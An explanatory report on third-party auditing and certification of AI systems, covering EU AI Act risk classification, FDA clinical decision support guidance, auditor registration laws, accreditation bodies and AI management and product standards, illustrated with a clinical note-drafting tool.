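# Third-party auditing of deployed AI systems: auditors, standards and the authority to certify

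## What is a third-party AI audit, and which AI systems can go without one?

A third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of both the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it. The practice is much older than AI. Accountants audit company books, and inspection firms check factories, food and toys. Some of these firms now examine AI. *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists EY and Deloitte from accountancy and Bureau Veritas and Intertek from technical inspection. Such firms assess AI against "principles, practices, standards, and legislation". Readers of an audit report need to know which of these the auditor used, because a supplier can satisfy voluntary principles and still break the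 law.

Legislators in the European Union and the United States reserve their strictest duties for certain uses of AI, which leaves out a good deal of widely used software, such as tools that draft clinical notes. Such a tool records the conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to write up the complaint, findings, medication and plan. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. A supplier sells the tool, and a hospital or practice (the "deployer" in EU terms) uses it. If the draft omits an allergy or adds an examination that never took place, and the doctor misses the error, the next clinician treats the patient based on a false record.

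### Who examines, and what they examine

Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements. Specialists classify it by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. When the supplier of the notes tool measures the tool's error rate, it is doing first-party assessment. When a hospital sends staff to question the supplier before buying, it is doing second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the tool. Third-party assessment comes from a body that neither supplies the tool nor has a user's interest in it. The same hospital is therefore a second party when it vets the tool and a first party when it reviews how its own doctors use it. An auditor still counts as a third party if the organisation it audits pays its fee, which is usually the case.

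Testing uses a fixed procedure to determine a characteristic of a system. A tester might play 500 recorded consultations to the notes tool and count the wrong drug doses in the drafts. An audit is broader. The auditor gathers evidence from documents, interviews, observation and often other people's test results, then judges how far that evidence meets the criteria. Certification is the written attestation that a third party issues if the result is good enough. A certification body can audit a client and then refuse the certificate. Accreditation is the attestation by another body, usually a national one, that the certification body is competent and impartial for a given kind of work. It does not cover the notes tool or its supplier. Certification and accreditation are often confused in marketing copy, and a supplier that advertises itself as "accredited" to a management standard usually means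 that it holds a certificate.

The thing under examination can be an organisation, a process, a product or a claim. For the notes tool these are four different jobs:

- An auditor who examines the supplier as an organisation looks at whether it assigns responsibility for AI risks, keeps records and corrects known faults.
- A process audit might cover the steps by which the supplier checks a new version of the language model before release.
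- For the product itself, the question is how often the drafts are wrong, and for which patients.
- A claim might be a line in the sales brochure, such as "saves each doctor an hour a day", which an auditor can try to verify from usage data.

The Canadian article describes a pilot organisational audit, in which EY planned to audit the AI practices of the bank ATB Financial. The best-known certificate in the field also concerns an organisation. It attests to an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, classes their work as third-party conformity assessment and points to separate standards for certifying a product and for putting a mark of conformity on it. A product certifier may use a management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests,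 but that certificate does not itself certify the product.

### How a system stays outside the EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines two groups of high-risk AI systems. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the safety laws in Annex I, if those laws require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Medical devices are among these products. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

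Most systems stay outside because neither route fits them. In health care, Annex III covers only emergency triage of patients, eligibility for public health services, and the pricing of health insurance, so it does not cover drafting a note. It also excludes software that ranks posts in a social feed, unless the software's purpose is to influence votes. The largest platforms do, however, face audits under a different EU law.

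A system whose use appears in Annex III can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that files incoming job applications by department could plausibly meet the first condition, but software that scores the applicants could not. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for the exemption even if they meet one of the conditions.

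The scope of this exemption depends on how its four conditions are interpreted. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, favour a narrow reading. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission denies the exemption to a component of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. A supplier also cannot rely on having a person approve each output. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that human intervention does not by itself take a use out of Annex III, since the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

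The supplier decides for itself whether Article 6(3) applies to its system. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", amended the Act in July 2026 but kept these duties and left Article 6(3) and the list in Annex III unchanged. However, suppliers no longer have to include a short summary of their grounds in the database entry, so an outsider can learn which condition a supplier relied on but not why it thought the condition applied.

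The notes tool's use is not on the list, so its supplier does not have to claim an exemption, register the tool under Article 6(3) or write an assessment that an authority could request. A hiring tool with a trivial role can therefore be easier for an outsider to find than a notes tool used across a whole hospital.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. AI that serves only user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component. Under the next paragraph, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, whatever its supplier calls it. A supplier that builds note-drafting into a regulated device could cite the efficiency clause, and a critic could respond that a drafted note that omits an allergy endangers the patient. The text does not settle which argument is correct.

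The main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A supplier that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

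### High-risk does not mean externally audited

Even after those dates, most suppliers of high-risk systems on the Annex III list will assess their own systems. For seven of the list's eight headings, the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the supplier checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Software that scores job applicants, grades exams or rates borrowers' creditworthiness is high-risk and is assessed this way.

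Where the law requires an outside assessor, it is a notified body, meaning a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated for work under a particular EU law and reported to the Commission. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can need one, and the new list of codes for notified bodies covers three types: remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The supplier of such a system may still choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

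For Annex I products, the sectoral law determines whether a third party must assess the system. Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when a product has a high-risk AI component, provided they also apply standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. Medical-device law is stricter. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls in class IIa or above, where a notified body must take part in the assessment. Transitional rules let notified bodies for devices assess the AI requirements too, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

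The high-risk label is thus a poor guide to whether an independent party has examined a system. It mainly determines what the supplier must do and document. The resulting risk files, logs and test records are of some use to a later auditor, and the supplier of an unlisted system may never have made such records.

### Where the FDA draws the line for clinical software

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act's list. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software functions that are medical devices, and may require its clearance or approval before they are sold. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules and stock management. Another covers electronic records that replace paper charts, within limits. A third covers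 some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January 2026, interprets the exclusion for decision support. A function must meet all four criteria to stay outside the device rules:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
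2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion matters most for AI. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what results they got. It also recommends that they identify the facts about the individual patient that are relevant to the output, including any that are missing. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the criterion because the professional has no time to check the output. It bases this on automation bias, people's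 tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows under time pressure.

In the FDA's view, software that issues a single specific diagnosis or treatment fails the third criterion because it directs the professional. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise qualifies. The January revision followed complaints about the 2022 version of the guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the agency imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

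The guidance does not mention tools that draft notes from recorded consultations, so we have to infer their status from its criteria and closest examples. A tool that only writes down what the doctor and patient said makes no recommendation, and a supplier that markets it purely for documentation has a good case that it is not a device. This holds even though the tool records audio, as long as the software uses the recording for the words spoken and not to measure the body. Adding other functions can change the tool's status.

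| Function of the notes tool | Likely position in the US | Nearest point in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note from the spoken words | Not a device | Patient reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, are among the non-device examples |
| Adds follow-up options, with the guideline and patient facts behind each | Not a device | Lists of next steps with a visible basis can meet all four criteria |
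| Proposes one diagnosis for the doctor to confirm | No enforcement, if it is the only clinically appropriate option | The policy on single recommendations |
| Adds follow-up options without showing the inputs or reasons | Device | Mammogram follow-up software that did not disclose its key variables |
| Warns of possible sepsis or stroke | Device | Alerts for life-threatening conditions |
| Analyses the sound of a voice or cough for signs of disease | Device | Software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs or recited sentences |
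| Sends treatment recommendations directly to the patient | Device | The exclusion covers recommendations to professionals only |

The easiest way for a supplier to cross the line by accident is to add a list of follow-up options without explaining them. A language model that has just summarised a visit can suggest next steps with almost no extra engineering, but it is much harder to show the doctor which facts led to each suggestion and what evidence supports it. To determine which side of the line a tool is on, an auditor should therefore read its current feature list and marketing, since both can change with a software update.

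When a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function, not the whole product. In a notes tool with a sepsis alert, the alert would be regulated but the note-drafting largely would not, so the accuracy of ordinary notes could still go unexamined.

In the EU the same additions can trigger stricter requirements, because device law there has no equivalent of the fourth criterion. A list of treatment options that shows its sources may fall outside the FDA's remit but still be a class IIa device in Europe. The supplier would then need a notified body, and from August 2028 the tool would also be high-risk under the AI Act. A version for emergency departments that ranked patients by urgency would also match the triage entry in the Act's Annex III.

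### What still binds the notes tool

The notes tool is still subject to other laws even though it is not in the high-risk category. Data-protection rules in the EU and health-privacy rules in the United States govern the recording and the patient's health data. Under the AI Act, the supplier and the hospital must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus softened this duty by adding that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

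The Act's transparency duties also apply to AI that generates text. Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marking of synthetic output, and suppliers of text-generating systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Software that writes a new document from a transcript fits that exemption poorly, though a supplier could argue otherwise.

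The Omnibus now lets suppliers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk category process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, which may help auditors. A hospital could use this to check whether the tool makes more errors for patients of one ethnic group than another. The European Union stated that the change creates no obligation to look for bias.

None of these rules requires an outsider to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and count the errors. For a tool that only drafts notes, this check happens if the supplier volunteers for it or a hospital makes it a condition of purchase.

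## Who can audit an AI system, and where does their authority come from?

Almost anyone can offer to audit an AI system. Some countries legally protect the titles of accountant and surveyor, but no jurisdiction appears to protect the title "AI auditor" in the same way.

Under California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. Auditors will pay an annual fee, supply information for the state to publish and show their registration number in advertisements (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Anyone can report misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Most of these rules concern conduct and disclosure, so a hospital will learn little from a registration number about whether the auditor can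 find errors in a clinical note.

The scope of the restriction depends on the word "covered". According to BABL AI, a specialist audit firm that supported the bill, an earlier version applied to audits that state law mandates. If "covered" still means that, unregistered firms will remain free to carry out a voluntary audit of the notes tool. Legislators also loosened the independence rules. A draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, and adds a general ban on interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

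Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. It sets out how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. California is organising the supply of auditors before the law requires many audits. Most audits are still voluntary, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, told CIO Dive that she expects more audits to be required later.

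### Who does the work

Certification bodies such as BSI, LRQA and DEKRA audited companies' quality, safety and security systems long before they began auditing AI. Accounting firms have experience weighing evidence and a disciplinary system of their own. Sensiba belongs to both groups, as an accounting firm accredited to certify AI management systems. California exempts licensed accountants from some of its new reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and leaves its Board of Accountancy to investigate complaints against them.

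Some firms specialise in examining AI. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports that more than 500 companies sell AI "assurance" in the UK, of which around 80 specialise in it. Assurance is the British term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and it covers audits, impact assessments and adversarial testing. Some specialists also train other auditors. BABL AI, for example, certifies auditors under its own programme, as does the civil-society organisation ForHumanity.

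Academics and journalists often audit systems without the supplier's consent, using public records, accounts they have paid for or the experience of users. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and published an analysis of racial disparities in the software that produced them. The notes tool would be harder to examine this way because medical consultations are confidential. A researcher could buy a licence and stage mock consultations, but would need a hospital's cooperation to learn how the tool performs with real patients.

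Governments also have their own examiners, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The institute concentrates on security risks and does not cover assurance across the whole industry, so it is unlikely to test an ordinary product such as the notes tool.

People in this field disagree about who counts as a third party. Groves and colleagues call an auditor a second party if it has a contract with the company it audits, and a third party only if it has none. Under the conformity-assessment definition, a certifier paid by the company is still a third party. Knowing who hired the auditor therefore helps a reader interpret a supplier's claim of an "independent third-party audit".

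### What an auditor can compel

None of these auditors has a general right to inspect a supplier's model, data or records. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists limited access to information as one of the four main barriers to the market. Clients worry about their trade secrets and security, or keep no usable records of how their systems work. Some auditors can examine a system's inner workings, while others see only documents. An auditor's access and the weight of its verdict depend on the authority behind the request.

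| Source of authority | What the auditor can compel | Who can withdraw the verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the client | Whatever access the contract grants | The auditor | The client loses a report it could show to buyers, who may never hear why |
| Accreditation | Nothing beyond the contract, though the certifier can refuse a certificate if the evidence is too thin | The certifier, for the certificate; the accreditation body, for the certifier's own status | The client must stop advertising the certificate, or find another accredited certifier |
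| Statute | The materials the law specifies | The auditor can correct its report; an authority or court decides whether it satisfies the law | Whatever penalties the law provides |
| Demand from a buyer or insurer | Whatever the supplier concedes to win the sale or the cover | The buyer or insurer, by no longer accepting it | A lost sale or lost cover |
| Publication | Nothing | The author or publisher, by correction or retraction | Public pressure, and sometimes an official investigation |

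An auditor's authority usually comes from a contract, which gives outsiders little protection when the auditor finds problems. For example, a company that supplies a notes tool to hospitals can limit the audit to its release process and keep a critical report private. If the auditor later discovers that the supplier misled it, it can withdraw its opinion, but confidentiality terms may stop it from telling the hospitals that relied on the report.

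Illinois's law SB 315, known as AISMA, covers developers of the most advanced AI models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), auditors get access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and identifies material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It must also give the report to the state agency in charge and to the attorney general.

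New York City's Local Law 144 already requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. DLA Piper overlooks it when it calls AISMA the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. Neither law does much to check the notes tool. The language model inside it may come from a developer that AISMA covers, but the audit would examine whether that developer complies with a safety law, not whether the clinical notes are accurate.

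Buyers can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't accept an audit, although they have no legal power to inspect it. An interviewee from a multinational consulting firm told Groves and colleagues that the firm had asked a company it worked with to go through certification. The interviewee called the process "very intensive" but said it also allowed the company to work with many of the consulting firm's peers. A large hospital group could similarly require the supplier of the notes tool to let an auditor chosen by the group check drafts against recordings every year, though a single small practice probably could not. An insurer could make a similar check a condition of liability cover.

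### The accreditation chain

Accreditation addresses a different problem, which is how a hospital can trust a certifier it has never dealt with. It works through a chain of four levels, and each level checks the one below:

1. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) is the international organisation of accreditation bodies. It took over the work of two predecessors, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), on 1 January 2026, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced. Global ACI (2026) is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, not an arm of any government. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, some of them through regional groups such as APAC in the Asia-Pacific, and those that pass can sign a mutual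 recognition arrangement.
2. National accreditation bodies assess certifiers. They include UKAS in the UK, ANAB in the United States, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands and NABCB in India. The British government appoints UKAS but does not run it, and ANAB is a subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute.
3. Certification bodies, once accredited, audit clients.
4. The client, here the supplier of the notes tool, has to show the certifier that its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001.

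The mutual recognition arrangement replaced separate ones run by IAF and ILAC. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes its principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A certificate from a Dutch-accredited certifier should therefore carry the same weight in London as one from a UKAS-accredited certifier. The arrangement binds only the accreditation bodies that sign it, so a hospital can still ask for more than the certificate.

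At the second level, accreditation bodies assess certifiers by reviewing their documents and observing their audits. In India, NABCB uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), on which the certifier lists its documents against each requirement and NABCB's assessors then add their findings. Some of the requirements come from ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems. During its pilot, UKAS observed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

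That pilot took at least 16 months to produce its first accreditation. Six certifiers had applied by July 2024, when UKAS was still deciding what its assessors needed to know, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). By September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to completion and 12 more in a second group, and it closed applications for the pilot on 30 September. On 17 November, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which it already held from the RvA. UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

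The requirements for certifiers changed while accreditation bodies were applying them. UKAS ran its pilot under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and now also lists ISO/IEC 42006. IAF (2025) reported that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then moved that certifier to the final text after publication. Two accredited certificates from different years may therefore come from certifiers held to different requirements.

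No accreditation body appears to publish a worldwide total of accredited AI certifiers, but announcements give a minimum. UKAS has accredited at least three: BSI, LRQA and ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). ANAB has accredited at least six: Sensiba, DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), ControlCase, Perry Johnson Registrars and, since March 2026, BSI (2026). Counting BSI once, that makes at least eight. The real number is probably much higher, since the UKAS pilot alone included 19 certifiers.

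Accreditation bodies withdraw accreditation, though rarely from certifiers of management systems. On 26 October 2026, UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026) listed 19 accreditations that UKAS had withdrawn over the previous 12 months. Most belonged to testing laboratories and inspection firms. Only one, held by ABAC Center of Excellence, was for certifying management systems. UKAS had also suspended the British Board of Agrément under four standards, including the one for certifying management systems.

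The list is hard to use for AI because it sorts entries by general standard and does not name the AI scheme. It shows that NQA Certification, one of the first seven firms in the pilot, resigned an accreditation for management systems in February 2026. A firm can hold more than one such accreditation, so the entry does not show whether NQA can issue accredited AI certificates. To find out, a hospital would have to check the firm's schedule of accreditation, which defines what UKAS has approved it to do.

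### What an unaccredited certificate is worth

Anyone can buy a copy of ISO/IEC 42001, audit a supplier against it and issue a certificate. If the issuer is not accredited, the certificate's credibility depends only on the issuer's reputation and the evidence in the audit report. No accreditation body has checked that the auditors understand AI, spent enough time on the audit or did not help build the system they approved. A hospital with a complaint about the audit has no accreditation body to take it to, and the mutual recognition arrangement does not cover the certificate.

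The work behind an unaccredited certificate can still be good. BSI's auditors were already competent before UKAS accredited BSI. A specialist firm with no accreditation that compares 500 drafts with their recordings may tell a hospital more about the notes tool than an accredited certifier that audits the supplier's management system. Accreditation makes it easier to trust a certifier without reading its work, which matters most to buyers who lack the time or knowledge to read it.

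Those buyers are also the easiest to mislead. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* page warns that ANAB is not affiliated with a body called AQAI, and tells readers to search its directory to confirm that an organisation is ANAB-accredited. Readers also need to check which schemes the accreditation covers, because a certifier accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI.

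### Certifying individual auditors

Accreditation bodies have also begun to approve schemes that certify people. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited two such schemes from the training and certification company PECB, one for "lead auditors" against ISO/IEC 42001 and one for "lead implementers", who set up the management system that an auditor later examines. PECB (2026) says it is the first body in the world with UKAS accreditation for this, though its competitor TRECCERT had announced in June that another accreditation body, ANAB, had accredited its own two schemes.

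Both accreditations use ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. It requires those bodies to base the assessment on an analysis of the job, keep the examination secure and reliable, and continue to check certified people after they pass. TRECCERT's exam takes place online under remote supervision and has a standard price of €699.

An individual who passes cannot issue an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because only an accredited certification body can. The credential also concerns a standard for management systems, so it is better evidence of the ability to audit policies and records than of the ability to test a language model. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, has a different entry requirement for its Advanced in AI Audit credential. Candidates must already hold an established qualification, such as certified public accountant or certified internal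 auditor (ISACA, *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*).

### Plans for a profession

The British government wants to build a profession around such credentials. In its September 2025 roadmap, it said that the quality of existing AI assurance certifications was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. To address this, it considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use (such as a bias audit), and accrediting their firms.

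The government chose to start with individual assurers. A consortium that includes professional bodies is to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurers need, and a map of the information that different kinds of assurance require. A certification or registration scheme would follow, possibly beginning with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

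The government judged the other two routes, process certification and accreditation, premature. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on best practice when they do not, and could make it harder for firms to improve their methods. It could also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites Common Criteria cybersecurity certification, which takes six months to a year on average. Accreditation would have limited effect in the near term because there were too few standards to accredit firms against. The roadmap gives auditors no right of access. Instead, the government promises guidelines on what clients should share and says it will later "explore levers" to put them into practice.

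*Going pro?* shows that such a profession would have a lot to settle. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published it with the Center for Democracy and Technology two months before the roadmap. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in auditing, model evaluation, standards or training, and asked them what AI assurance is for, what a third-party profession could contribute and what it would need to work well.

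The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that this requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They doubted one person could have all three in depth and preferred mixed teams. They disagreed on other points, including what "audit" means. Some with a background in finance wanted to restrict the term to examinations with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients.

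The auditors wanted common standards but criticised the existing ones. One said a company could meet some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Others would accept imperfect standards as a way to get started.

Nearly all interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation for auditors. The two main worries were that clients may be unable to tell a rigorous credential from one that means little, and that experienced auditors may see no need for a new certificate, in which case holding one could suggest that an auditor is a beginner. Credentials could also become outdated quickly. One interviewee estimated that evaluation methods for AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

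Interviewees said that regulation and the market would create demand for audits. One proposed mandatory annual audits from 2027, which would give the industry time to prepare and companies a reason to keep their records in order. Another warned that complicated legal requirements favour the largest firms, and said that the EU's Digital Services Act had led to the Big Four accounting firms taking most of its audit market.

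The fifteen interviews by Groves and colleagues can show that practitioners disagree, but they are too few to show how common each view is. Most interviewees also stand to gain from a larger audit industry, and many named their own organisation as the best one to run certification, so their criticisms of their own tools are more persuasive than their support for an auditing profession. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that their interviewees' incentives may conflict.

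Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, with separate tracks for skills such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. An auditor of the notes tool might then combine a technical track with one in health care. Two interviewees added that somebody, probably a regulator, must be able to punish malpractice. The UK's voluntary code would not by itself give anyone that power. California's agency will not be able to remove auditors from its register until 2029.

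## Which standards can an AI system or its operator be audited against?

An auditor needs requirements that can be checked against evidence, such as "Keep a record of each incident." An auditor could check this one at the supplier of the notes tool by taking 20 complaints from a hospital's help desk and looking for each in the supplier's incident log. If the standard defines "incident" clearly, two auditors who find a complaint missing should report the same failure.

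An auditor can't apply the principle "be fair" without first deciding what fairness means. It might mean that the tool makes as many errors for patients with a strong accent as for everyone else, or only as many serious errors. The auditor would also have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, so two competent auditors could examine the same drafts and reach opposite verdicts. In ISO's standards, an auditor can recognize requirements by the word "shall" and recommendations by the word "should".

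When standards writers turn a principle into something auditable, they usually lose part of it. The *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, breaks each principle into outcomes, processes and evidence. Under transparency, one outcome is that users get accessible information about the system's purpose, limitations and risks. A process for achieving it is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. An auditor can check for that document in minutes, but the supplier of the notes tool could have an excellent policy and still sell to doctors who have never heard that the tool works poorly when two people talk at once.

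Good audit guidance covers the effects of a policy as well as the policy itself. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets out what the auditor should check for each control. For assurance policies, the auditor examines whether reviews led to any updates in the past 12 months, and whether the organisation tracks audit findings until it has dealt with them. A supplier would find this evidence hard to fabricate shortly before an audit.

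### Standards for organisations and processes

ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, is the main standard against which organisations can be certified. It applies to those that develop, provide or use AI, so both the supplier of the notes tool and a hospital that uses it can seek certification.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, covers similar ground as voluntary guidance. It has four functions:

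- Govern: set policies and assign responsibility for AI risks.
- Map: establish what the system is for and whom it could harm.
- Measure: assess the risks and track them over time.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Each function in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) lists outcomes, one of which is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST does not specify how much evidence is enough or which results are acceptable, and it does not issue certificates. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework has "no direct certification path". An auditor can still use it if auditor and client agree in advance what evidence would satisfy each outcome. But a supplier that calls itself "NIST AI RMF certified" holds a certificate under another organisation's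 scheme, and a buyer should ask who runs it.

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) also audited the framework itself, along with a British toolkit and an EU checklist, reading each line by line for security weaknesses. Five researchers did the reading and four industry experts validated it. One of their measures, the "compliance-security gap", reflects the possibility that an organisation can follow a framework fully and remain insecure. An auditor who reports only on conformity would miss such a weakness.

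ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, covers only the assessment of how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. The supplier of the notes tool might use it to work out what happens to patients whose speech the tool transcribes badly, or to doctors who gradually stop checking the drafts. According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, the standard is not certifiable on its own but supports compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, which requires impact assessment. An auditor can use ISO/IEC 42005 to judge whether an assessment was thorough, but the supplier may not learn whether the assessment predicted the right harms until the tool is in use.

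### Standards for products and claims

ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. It contains no criteria for a notes tool. Those criteria come from a certification scheme, which specifies the requirements, the tests, the rule for granting a certificate and any checks afterwards. A supplier therefore can't be certified to ISO/IEC 17065, but an accredited product certifier can issue it a certificate under a named scheme. A hospital has to read that scheme to learn what the certificate means.

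ISO lists ISO/IEC 42007, which will cover how to develop and operate conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, as a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the draft August 2026 and lists 3 November as the end of public comment (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). Scheme owners don't have to wait for the final text, but for now they have no agreed international guidance specific to AI.

A product certificate also covers a particular version and configuration. Two hospitals might run the same notes tool with different templates and connections to patient records, and only one set-up may resemble what the certifier tested. AIUC, an AI certification and insurance company, made a related point about banks in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. It said that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish that the system built on it is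 properly controlled.

Accountants can use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, to examine a company's claim. It applies to assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, and covers almost any subject that can be measured against suitable criteria. These criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim "saves each doctor an hour a day" is too vague to meet these requirements. The supplier would first have to say which doctors it means, over what period, and whether the hour accounts for the time they spend correcting drafts.

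An ISAE 3000 report gives one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the accountant gives a positive opinion, for example that the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. With limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Both levels cover only what the supplier claimed, so a favourable report on time savings may contain nothing about the accuracy of the notes.

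American accountants do related work under SOC 2, attesting to a service company's controls over customer data. Software buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, but it doesn't cover how an AI model behaves.

### Three schemes that look at the AI system

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs CertifAIEd, a scheme that certifies products against ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to IEEE, the supplier and the scheme first agree on the scope, and an "ethics profiling" step then determines the level of risk and which criteria apply. CertifAIEd's transparency specification, IEEE (2022), has up to three levels of criteria, which allows a more detailed assessment of some products than others.

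The product must meet every applicable criterion to pass. The supplier collects the evidence, an assessor comments on it, and the supplier then writes a "Case for Ethics" explaining how the product conforms. A separate certifier reviews the file and decides whether to grant the certificate, according to IEEE. This process resembles reviewing a written argument more than running a laboratory test. For example, if a supplier submitted its own comparison of error rates across accents, the verdict would depend heavily on how well the supplier had designed that comparison.

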